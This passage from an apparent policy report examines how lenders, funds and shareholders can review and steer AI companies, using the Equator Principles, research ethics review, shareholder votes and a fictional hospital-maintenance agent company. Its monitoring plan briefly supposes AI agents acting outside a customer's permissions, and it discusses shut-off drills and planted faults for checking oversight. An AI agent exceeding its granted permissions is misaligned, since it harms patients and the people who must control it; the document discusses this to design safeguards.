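Borrowers in categories A and B must promise in the loan contract to follow a plan for managing the harm, report on it at least once a year and, where relevant, close the site safely. A borrower that breaks these promises gets time to fix the problem, and if it doesn't, the bank can declare a default. The promise about closure would suit AI agents too. For example, the maintenance company could agree to a plan for removing its agents from a hospital and returning the work to technicians.

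The Principles apply to every industry, so a bank that follows them would have to apply them to a project loan for a large data centre. They concern the environmental and social effects of the project itself, so the review would probably cover the centre's emissions and its effects on neighbours, but not which AI models a tenant trains there.

The best evidence of the Principles' effect comes from ordinary corporate loans, which the Principles mostly don't cover. In *The Economic Consequences of Firms’ Commitment to ESG Practices*, Amiram, Gavious and colleagues studied four large American banks that adopted the Principles between 2003 and 2006. They compared the banks' loans before and after adoption with loans from banks that had not yet adopted the Principles or never did. Adoption raised the chance that a contract contained an environmental covenant by about 19 percentage points. It also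 added about 164 words on environmental matters, compared with an average of 256 such words per contract.

Loans with such covenants also became more likely to end early or be renegotiated, which Amiram and colleagues take as a sign that the banks enforced them. That is plausible, but banks renegotiate loans for many reasons, and the data don't record why. Borrowers' emissions scores, which are ratings rather than measurements of pollution, rose by about eight points out of 100. Cleaner companies may have chosen these banks. To check for this in their interest rate results, Amiram and colleagues looked only at companies that used the same bank before and after adoption, and still found that rates fell.

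Cheaper loans give borrowers a reason to accept the review. *The impact of equator principles on project loans* (Power and Tandja-M., 2025) found lower rates for companies that borrowed from banks following the Equator Principles. *Banking on the equator* (2007) concluded that banks adopted the Principles to signal responsible conduct. A bank that wants a good reputation can still review projects properly, but it has less reason to be strict where outsiders can't see the review.

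BankTrack's *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026) examined 37 projects in high-risk industries for evidence that each company had consulted local people and given them a way to complain. In 24 projects it found no evidence of one or both, and in 16 of those it found evidence of neither. BankTrack's *Trust Us, We're Equator Banks, Part II* found that seven of nine projects had not given affected people adequate documents. BankTrack campaigns against many of these projects. A company may also have consulted people without publishing the fact, but it has to publicize a complaints process for local people to be able to use it.

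Eight of those 24 projects lacked evidence of only one of the two, so some companies were doing part of what the Principles require. Banks can also leave the Principles. The four that Amiram and colleagues studied, Citi, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan, were no longer signatories by March 2024. They said the Principles would continue to inform their work (Jessop, Binnie and Kerber, 2024, *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles*). The number of signatories has since fallen from 138 to 126, according to BankTrack.

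### Choosing how a review works

| Choice | Stanford | US biology policy | Equator Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | Professors from several fields | The scientist's institution, then a national body | The bank, with an independent consultant for riskier projects |
| When | After the funder likes the proposal, before it pays | Before the agency decides | Before the loan, then during it |
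| Who can refuse | The funder, on the panel's advice | The agency, though some work is banned outright | Each bank |
| What the public sees | Overall results | A yearly report on recommendations | A summary of the assessment for riskier projects; project names if the client agrees |
| If the project changes | A yearly check with the grant report | Work stops if the risk rises | Monitoring and covenants |

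In all three systems, the funder usually makes the final decision. This makes it clear who is responsible, but a funder that badly wants a project can ignore the reviewers' advice. A fund could require its manager to explain to the limited partners in writing any decision to overrule the reviewers.

Publishing the review would let outsiders check it, but founders may be less candid if rivals can read their answers. For the maintenance company, a reasonable compromise would be to publish the risks and promises but keep the technical details private until the company has fixed any weakness a criminal could use.

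A review should come early enough that the project can still change, but late enough that there is something to examine. One Stanford researcher had already collected the data when the panel raised concerns about how to collect it. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that reviewers should also look at research after it is finished, partly because some researchers treat approval as a hurdle. This would also teach reviewers which of their worries were justified.

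AI products change faster than dams, so the biology rule about stopping work is the best model for them. The founders could agree to pause a new feature and tell the reviewers whenever the agents gain access to a new type of system, such as the controls of a power station.

### How applicants get around a review

Applicants can pass a prior review most easily when the reviewer is lenient. Stanford's review panel supported every proposal in its first year, which may mean that the applicants fixed their problems or that the panel asked for too little. At least one panel member had wanted to veto several projects. A sponsor could test its reviewers by occasionally giving them an invented proposal with a serious flaw.

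A company can also describe a project so that the rules don't apply. Truthout's *Big Banks Just Flunked Their Own Test on Climate, Indigenous Rights* explains that the energy company Enbridge paid for its Line 3 oil pipeline from general corporate funds. The Principles cover loans for particular projects, so the banks that lent to Enbridge didn't have to apply them to the pipeline. An AI company could likewise raise money for "general purposes" and spend it on a product that would have needed a review. The sponsor can prevent this by reviewing everything the company plans to do, whichever part the money pays for.

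Finally, an applicant can take a rejected project to another funder, which limits how much harm the review can prevent. Bernstein and colleagues cite this option to defend Stanford's review against the charge that it threatens academic freedom. The US biology policy doesn't ban privately funded research either, and the government says a ban would require a new law. But institutions that receive federal money must report any such research each year, so the government at least learns about it.

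Suppose nine in ten companies accept a fund's review, reviewers find seven in ten of the serious problems at those companies, and the companies fix four in five of the problems found. The review then leads to fixes for about half of all serious problems (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8). If only three in ten companies accept the review, the share falls to 17%, and even reviewers who found every problem would raise it only to 24%. Such a fund should work on getting more companies to accept the review before it hires better reviewers.

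Several funds could use the same review, which would make it harder for founders to avoid. The funds would have to take care with competition law. Under the guidance on the Equator Principles website, banks must make their own decisions about each client and may not take part in a collective boycott. Funds could therefore share a set of questions and, with the company's permission, the reviewers' report, while each decides separately whether to invest.

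### Conditions on public money for AI

The European Union has long reviewed the ethics of research before funding it. Under Horizon 2020, its research programme from 2014 to 2020, applicants filled in a checklist and every proposal in line for funding went through an ethics review, as *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes. If a proposal needed screening, two or more outside experts screened it and could call for a deeper assessment. In complex cases, the European Research Council, which funds basic research, also writes the applicants' safeguards into the grant contract, Waeiss and colleagues report. Stanford's applicants make commitments too, but a contract gives the funder a clearer remedy if applicants break them.

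The successor programme, Horizon Europe, was still funding AI research in 2025 and 2026. In the AI section of its checklist, applicants state whether a system could harm society, including through uses its developers didn't intend. The checklist covers many projects, but applicants fill it in before the experts review it, and an applicant who sees no danger may give the experts little to examine.

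Governments also fund safety research directly. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, launched a fund called the Alignment Project in 2025. Such funding can produce useful methods, but it places no conditions on public money for other AI work.

In its letter to the National Science Foundation, Stanford HAI suggested an easy way to add such a condition. Applicants already describe how their research could benefit society, so the foundation could also ask there how it could do harm, and add one or two reviewers who know the subject.

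Governments that provide computing time have an advantage over those that give money, because they supply the time gradually. Suppose a public computing centre grants a team a year of time to train a model that finds faults in hospital software. If the team starts training the model to exploit those faults in month four, the centre can stop the work that day and keep the remaining eight months. A funder that had paid for the year in advance would have to ask for its money back. The centre would need to know what the team was training, so the grant should require the team to report any change of purpose.

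### Whether a venture deal could wait

Stanford's panel and applicants exchange comments over one or two weeks. Venture investors in the older survey took 83 days on average to close a deal, which leaves plenty of time for a review like this. But at the height of the boom, some investors finished their due diligence in days. A review that took the 90 days allowed by the US biology policy would be too slow for almost any venture fund.

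The review could happen after the fund and the founders sign a term sheet, a short, mostly non-binding outline of the deal. Founders commonly promise at that point not to seek other offers for a month or more while lawyers write the contracts. Like Stanford's institute, the fund would already have decided it wanted the project, so the reviewers would see only a few companies a year. For the maintenance company, the timetable might look like this.

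| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | The fund and the founders sign the term sheet |
| 4 | The founders send two pages on the risks and what they will do about them |
| 8 | An AI engineer and a hospital technician send comments |
| 10 | The reviewers and the founders discuss the comments |
| 14 | The founders send written promises, and the reviewers make a recommendation |
| 30 | The lawyers finish a contract that includes the promises, and the fund pays |

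Suppose the founders correctly warn that hospitals may lose the ability to repair their own software, and promise to encourage them to keep their technicians. The hospital technician can see from experience that this promise won't work, because a hospital short of money will cut those jobs anyway, and suggests that the agents leave one repair in 20 to people. If there are 10,000 repairs a month and each takes two hours, that is 1,000 hours of work a month, or about six full-time jobs across all the customers. That probably isn't enough practice for every hospital, so the reviewers also ask for a yearly drill in which technicians repair each main system by hand.

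If each reviewer spends ten hours, the review adds about a sixth to the 118 hours that investors in the survey spent on a typical deal. The fund would need a list of reviewers who could start within days, had signed confidentiality agreements and didn't work for a rival.

Two weeks is long enough to question the founders' plans but not to check their facts. The engineers who search the company's logs need about three weeks, so they should start on the first day. The fund should give the reviewers the results before it pays, in case the results change the recommendation.

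The manager could save time by borrowing the Equator categories and sending only category A companies to outside reviewers. But a manager who wants to close quickly has a reason to put a risky company in category B. The fund could avoid this by agreeing with its limited partners on a fixed rule that puts a company in category A if its product can change a hospital's or power company's systems without a person's approval.

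The timetable would fail for a company with several offers, because it might refuse to wait even two weeks. Such a company could instead arrange its own review before it starts raising money and show the report to every investor. No fund would then lose the deal by asking for a review, but the company would choose the reviewers, and the report could be out of date by the time anyone read it. Alternatively, the fund could pay part of the money at signing and the rest after the review, but the review would then come too late for the fund to refuse the whole deal.

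Even a good review ends with promises, most of which the founders will keep or break after day 30. By then the fund will be a shareholder and can no longer withhold the $30 million.

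## Using votes, engagement and sale after investing

The fictional fund has paid the maintenance company $30 million and can't take it back, but it can still put pressure on the founders. Investors call this stewardship. The table lists the usual steps, from gentlest to most forceful.

| Step | What the sponsor does | What the company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a meeting | Questions managers or directors in private | Very little |
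| Write jointly | Signs a letter with other investors | Embarrassment, if the letter becomes public |
| File or support a proposal | Asks all shareholders to vote on a request | A public count of how many shareholders disagree with it |
| Vote against directors | Opposes the people responsible | Directors lose support and occasionally their seats |
| Refuse the next round | Puts in no more money | New investors ask why |
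| Sell | Gives up its shares | A lower share price, if many others sell |

Each step works partly because the company expects the next one, so a company can easily ignore a letter from an investor that has never opposed a director.

### What private investors lack

An investor who has held at least $2,000 of shares in a listed American company for three years can ask for a vote on a proposal. Private companies have no such system. Their investors vote mainly on matters named in their contracts and often need the company's consent to sell their shares.

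Organised stewardship has also focused on listed companies. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) draws on 60 interviews and six roundtables with 62 institutional investors, most of whom worked on public shares.

Private investors can influence a company through the next funding round and, in some cases, a board seat. Suppose the maintenance company wants another $100 million in two years, and the fund has the right to buy a tenth of the new shares. If the fund declines, the founders can probably find the $10 million elsewhere. But new investors will wonder why a shareholder who has seen the incident log doesn't want more shares, and that could cost the company far more than $10 million.

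The manager should tell the founders months ahead what would lead the fund to refuse to invest in the next round, while they can still address it. The threat is weakest when the company is doing very well, because new investors will worry less about a refusal and the fund will badly want the shares.

### The coalition on ethical AI

The investors mentioned earlier, who pressed technology companies to publish AI principles, belong to the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI. The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit that scores 200 technology companies, organises the coalition. As of November 2025, the coalition had 64 investors with $11.3 trillion in assets, according to the Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025). Small groups of investors contact each company and share what they learn with the other members.

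In the first phase, from 2022 to 2024, the coalition approached 44 companies, and 19 of them published their first AI principles. The coalition probably prompted some of them to do so, but the timing suggests that other things mattered too. Of 100 companies that the Alliance had assessed since 2020, 15 had principles in 2021 and 30 had them by early 2023. The coalition only started approaching companies in September 2022, so some of the new principles probably came before that.

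Later data point the same way. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* lists nine companies that first published principles in 2025. According to the coalition's records, four of them had replied to its investors and five had not. The coalition had approached two of those five and had never approached the other three.

The coalition had approached only 76 of the 200 companies, but these still made up six of the nine. However, it had often chosen companies because they lacked principles, and only such companies could publish them for the first time. The most direct evidence is that some companies privately told the coalition its pressure had started or sped up their work. The Alliance doesn't say how many did, and it has an interest in the coalition's success.

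The coalition could find out more by choosing at random which companies to approach first. If it listed 40 companies that hadn't adopted principles and wrote to 20 this year, the other 20 would show what happens without a letter. Even then, if eight companies in one group adopted principles and four in the other did, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The Alliance reports that 52 of the 76 companies (68%) responded, but it counts a bare acknowledgement as a response. The 52 include Alphabet and Amazon, which the Alliance also lists among the giants that avoided dialogue. Only 31 of the 76 (about 41%) agreed to meet. Of the five largest technology companies, only Microsoft took an active part.

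Published principles are also the easiest thing to ask for. Of the 200 companies in the latest assessment, 77 had public principles and 24 explained how they govern AI internally. None showed that it had comprehensively assessed how its AI affects human rights.

Microsoft has come closest. Some of its shareholders worried that government agencies were using its products to abuse people's rights, so the company hired the law firm Foley Hoag to investigate and published the findings. This was a much better result than a set of principles, because someone outside the company examined what it was doing.

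### The joint statement of October 2026

The investors with over $11 trillion in assets who published joint expectations in October 2026 are probably the same coalition, since the assets and subjects match. Caldecott lists the subjects as published principles and policies, board oversight, evidence that companies carry out their policies, and impact assessments. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Investor Statement on Ethical AI* (2024) contained nearly the same requests more than two years earlier.

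Repeating the request is reasonable because so few companies have met it. But a company could meet it in full without telling a power company how to shut off its agents. At a large investor conference that month, Caldecott heard many calls for AI policies and very little about what they should contain. The coalition could add a few requests that are harder to meet with a document alone, such as the date and result of the last shut-off drill.

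The Alliance now recommends stronger steps against companies that don't respond, including formal talks with their boards, public lists of their names, and shareholder proposals. It has already published a list showing which companies replied.

### Shareholder proposals from 2024 to 2026

Most American shareholder proposals are advisory, so a board can ignore even one that wins. Boards still pay attention to a large minority vote, because the same shareholders elect the directors. In 2024 the union federation AFL-CIO asked Apple and Netflix to report on how they use AI and what ethical rules they follow. The proposals received 37.5% of the vote at Apple and 43.3% at Netflix. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, a proposal on AI and misinformation received about 18% the same year.

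Support was often lower in 2025. The shareholder group Majority Action counted 18 AI proposals that went to a vote that year (*AI Stewardship in Motion*, 2026). Eight won more than 20% of the votes that company insiders didn't control, and five of those won more than 30%.

Three of the year's proposals were at Alphabet, and all failed. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025) reports that they came from the conservative National Legal and Policy Center, the Christian firm Inspire Investing, and the Canadian group SHARE. These groups want different things, so a shareholder who supports one proposal may well oppose another.

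In 2026 more than 40 investors backed a proposal for Alphabet to report on the risks of governments using its cloud and AI services. Marcela Pinilla of Zevin Asset Management, which led the group, wanted to know whether Google can see what a government does with its tools and whether it would step in if it found misuse. Nolan (2026), in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, reports that the investors managed $1.15 trillion but held about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of the company. The $11.3 trillion behind the ethical AI coalition also includes a great deal of money invested elsewhere.

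Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported the proposal too. But Alphabet (2026) recommended voting against every shareholder proposal, and all ten failed at the meeting on 5 June.

Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs the Norwegian fund, doesn't support every AI proposal. It opposed one about the improper use of outside data to develop AI because the company didn't appear to have significant gaps in managing that risk. It also opposes proposals that dictate detailed methods or unrealistic deadlines. A proposal to "report on AI safety" would avoid both problems but might produce only promotional material. A proposal requiring a particular shut-off test might be more useful but get fewer votes.

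### Why these proposals lose

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of its Class B shares, which have ten votes each. At the 2026 annual meeting, a proposal to give every share one vote got 31% of the vote. The data company sec-api.io estimates in *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) that it would have got 96% without the Class B shares. On that estimate, the other shareholders cast only about a third of the votes (31/96), so a proposal they all supported would still lose by a wide margin.

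The same ratio also helps interpret other results. PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* records 12.37% support for a yearly report on the risks of misusing data in AI. If all the Class B shares opposed it, about 38% of the other votes were in favour. A sponsor should make this adjustment before concluding that nobody cares about a subject.

American securities rules further strengthen founder control. Under rules from 2020, a company can leave out a repeated proposal if support in the most recent vote on the subject was below 5% after one vote in five years, 15% after two, or 25% after three or more. These percentages include founders' votes, so reaching 25% at Alphabet would take about 77% of the votes outside Class B.

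The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these rules, has also made it easier for companies to leave proposals out. In February 2025 its staff returned to judging an issue by its importance to the particular company rather than to society. SHARE's *Investor Briefing on Responsible AI* (2026) distinguishes risks to one company from risks across the market and from investors' own effects on society. The staff's approach favours proposals about risks to one company, which are the least likely to address harm to outsiders.

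In November 2025 the staff also said they would stop ruling on most disputes over excluded proposals until the following October. Until then, a company that judged it had good reason could leave a proposal out, and the shareholder would have to sue or complain publicly.

Investors are still filing proposals. Shareholders voted on more than 175 proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta combined in five years, or about 12 per company per year, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*. For the 2027 meetings, SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* lists proposals at those three companies and Oracle. In these, investors ask the companies to report the revenue their AI products earn and the revenue needed for a competitive return on the money spent.

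These proposals concern shareholders' returns, so they may win more votes than proposals about harm to outsiders. They could still help outsiders a little, since a company that has to show its AI spending is profitable may build more slowly. But the same pressure could instead lead it to push its products into hospitals sooner to earn revenue.

SOC Investment Group also wrote to three of Anthropic's banks in October 2026, asking them to postpone the company's stock-market listing. The listing went ahead the next month. The banks would have given up large fees by agreeing, and they faced few consequences for refusing.

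### Votes against directors

Before voting against a director over AI, an investor has to know who is responsible for it. About a third of S&P 500 companies disclosed some board oversight of AI in 2024, nearly twice the share a year earlier, according to the data firm ISS-Corporate. But a company can claim this oversight just by adding "artificial intelligence" to a committee's duties, so the investor should also ask how often the committee discusses AI and whether it has ever delayed a product.

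Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, said in its 2025 policy that it might recommend voting against directors if poor oversight of AI had caused material harm to shareholders. Under that wording, harm to hospital patients would matter only if shareholders were harmed too, so an investor that cares about outsiders needs its own voting policy.

Founders can use their votes to keep directors in office as easily as to defeat proposals. In 2025 Page received 10.12 billion votes in favour and 2.38 billion (19%) against, according to TechGraph's *Alphabet Shareholders Reject All 13 Proposals, Re-elect Entire Board*. If Class B shareholders cast about two thirds of the votes, as they did in 2026, and all supported Page, more than half of the other votes were against him.

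Large shareholders also have to be careful about what they threaten. Investors with more than 5% of a listed company can usually file a short ownership form if they don't seek to influence control. SEC staff said in 2025 that an investor may lose this option if it makes its support for directors depend on a particular change. It would then have to file a longer form and update it more often, which is expensive for a fund manager with large stakes in thousands of companies. An investor that wants to keep using the short form can still vote against a director, but is less free to say beforehand what would change its vote.

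### Selling the shares

Selling ends an investor's votes and its access to managers, so it makes sense only after the other steps have failed or when the investor no longer wants the profit. *The AI backlash is hitting sustainable investors* (Ellmen, 2026) describes funds that bought technology shares before the AI boom and now find them harder to justify. New York State has paused data centre development for a year, and more than 500 American municipalities have blocked or restricted it, so an investor might sell to avoid a loss as well as to make a point.

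Selling every large AI company is risky for a fund that investors compare with an index. If the seven that make up a fifth of the MSCI World Index returned 20 percentage points more than the rest in a year, a fund without them would fall about four points behind the index. Few managers could justify that gap to clients for several years in a row.

The models described earlier suggest that when an investor sells its shares, someone else will usually buy them. A venture fund can often choose the buyer, though a public shareholder can't. If one buyer offers the fictional fund $600 million for its stake and another offers $590 million and agrees to keep the safety terms, the fund can give up $10 million to leave the company with a more careful owner. The limited partners should agree to this in advance, since most of the $10 million would be theirs.

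### When investors want fewer limits

Investors can also push a company to weaken its safeguards. In its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government's response threatened Anthropic's business well beyond the military contract, and some of the company's investors reportedly urged it to calm the dispute. Doing so wouldn't necessarily have meant dropping the two limits, but an investor who cared only about revenue would have accepted a settlement that dropped them.

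Investors in Alphabet, by contrast, asked for more oversight of government contracts. But they held very few shares, while Anthropic's backers include Amazon and Google, which supply its computing power and sell its models. The investors with the most influence over a developer may also have the strongest business reasons to end a dispute quickly.

The fictional fund could face the same temptation. Suppose a power company offers the maintenance company $40 million a year if the agents can start installing repairs before the shut-off drill. If buyers value the company at ten times its revenue, the contract would add $400 million to its value and $40 million to the fund's 10% stake. By the earlier estimate, the fund's own expected loss from a disaster is at most $6 million.

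Before investing, the manager should therefore list the limits the fund will never ask the founders to relax, and give the founders a copy. If the manager later calls about the power company, the founders can point to the list.

### A monitoring plan for the maintenance company

The fund's contract already sets some tests and remedies, and the manager has chosen thresholds for a new assessment. The plan below sets out who watches for trouble and how the fund responds.

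| Warning sign | Who watches | What the fund does |
|---|---|---|
| An agent acts outside a customer's permissions | The company's engineers, who search the logs weekly | Asks the hospital to stop its agents until the engineers find the cause |
| A customer reports a failure before the company does | The fund's engineer, who calls three hospitals a month | Meets the founders within a week and demands the full log search |
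| Technicians reject almost no repairs | The fund's engineer | Plants harmless faults to see whether anyone is still checking |
| A hospital has only one technician who can repair a main system | The hospital | Asks the company to leave more repairs there to people |
| The company plans to change the agents' model | The fund's director | Checks the new test results before the release |
| The insurer cancels or narrows its cover | The manager | Opposes new power company contracts until the company replaces the cover |
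| An engineer resigns over safety | The fund's director | Offers that engineer a private conversation |
| Anyone asks to relax a limit | A committee of limited partners | Requires the manager's reasons in writing before the fund consents |

An engineer working two days a month at $1,500 a day would cost $36,000 a year, or $252,000 over seven years, which is less than 1% of the investment. The engineer should report to the limited partners' committee as well as the manager, because the manager may not want bad news just before a sale.

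Suppose that in the sixteenth month, a hospital tells the engineer that a faulty repair delayed blood test results for two days. The founders reported it after five days, although the contract allows only 72 hours. They blame a busy month. The manager demands the log search, which finds two more failures that nobody reported. The fund and two other investors then write to the founders, giving them 30 days to put one person in charge of incidents. If they don't, the fund will not invest in the next round and will explain why to anyone who asks.

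The manager shouldn't work through these steps in order if people are in danger. If an agent is changing systems without permission, the hospital should switch it off at once, and the letters can come later.

The plan also has to continue after the fund sells its shares. Before the sale, the engineer should show the hospitals how to search the logs and run the drills, and check that their own contracts give them the right to do both.
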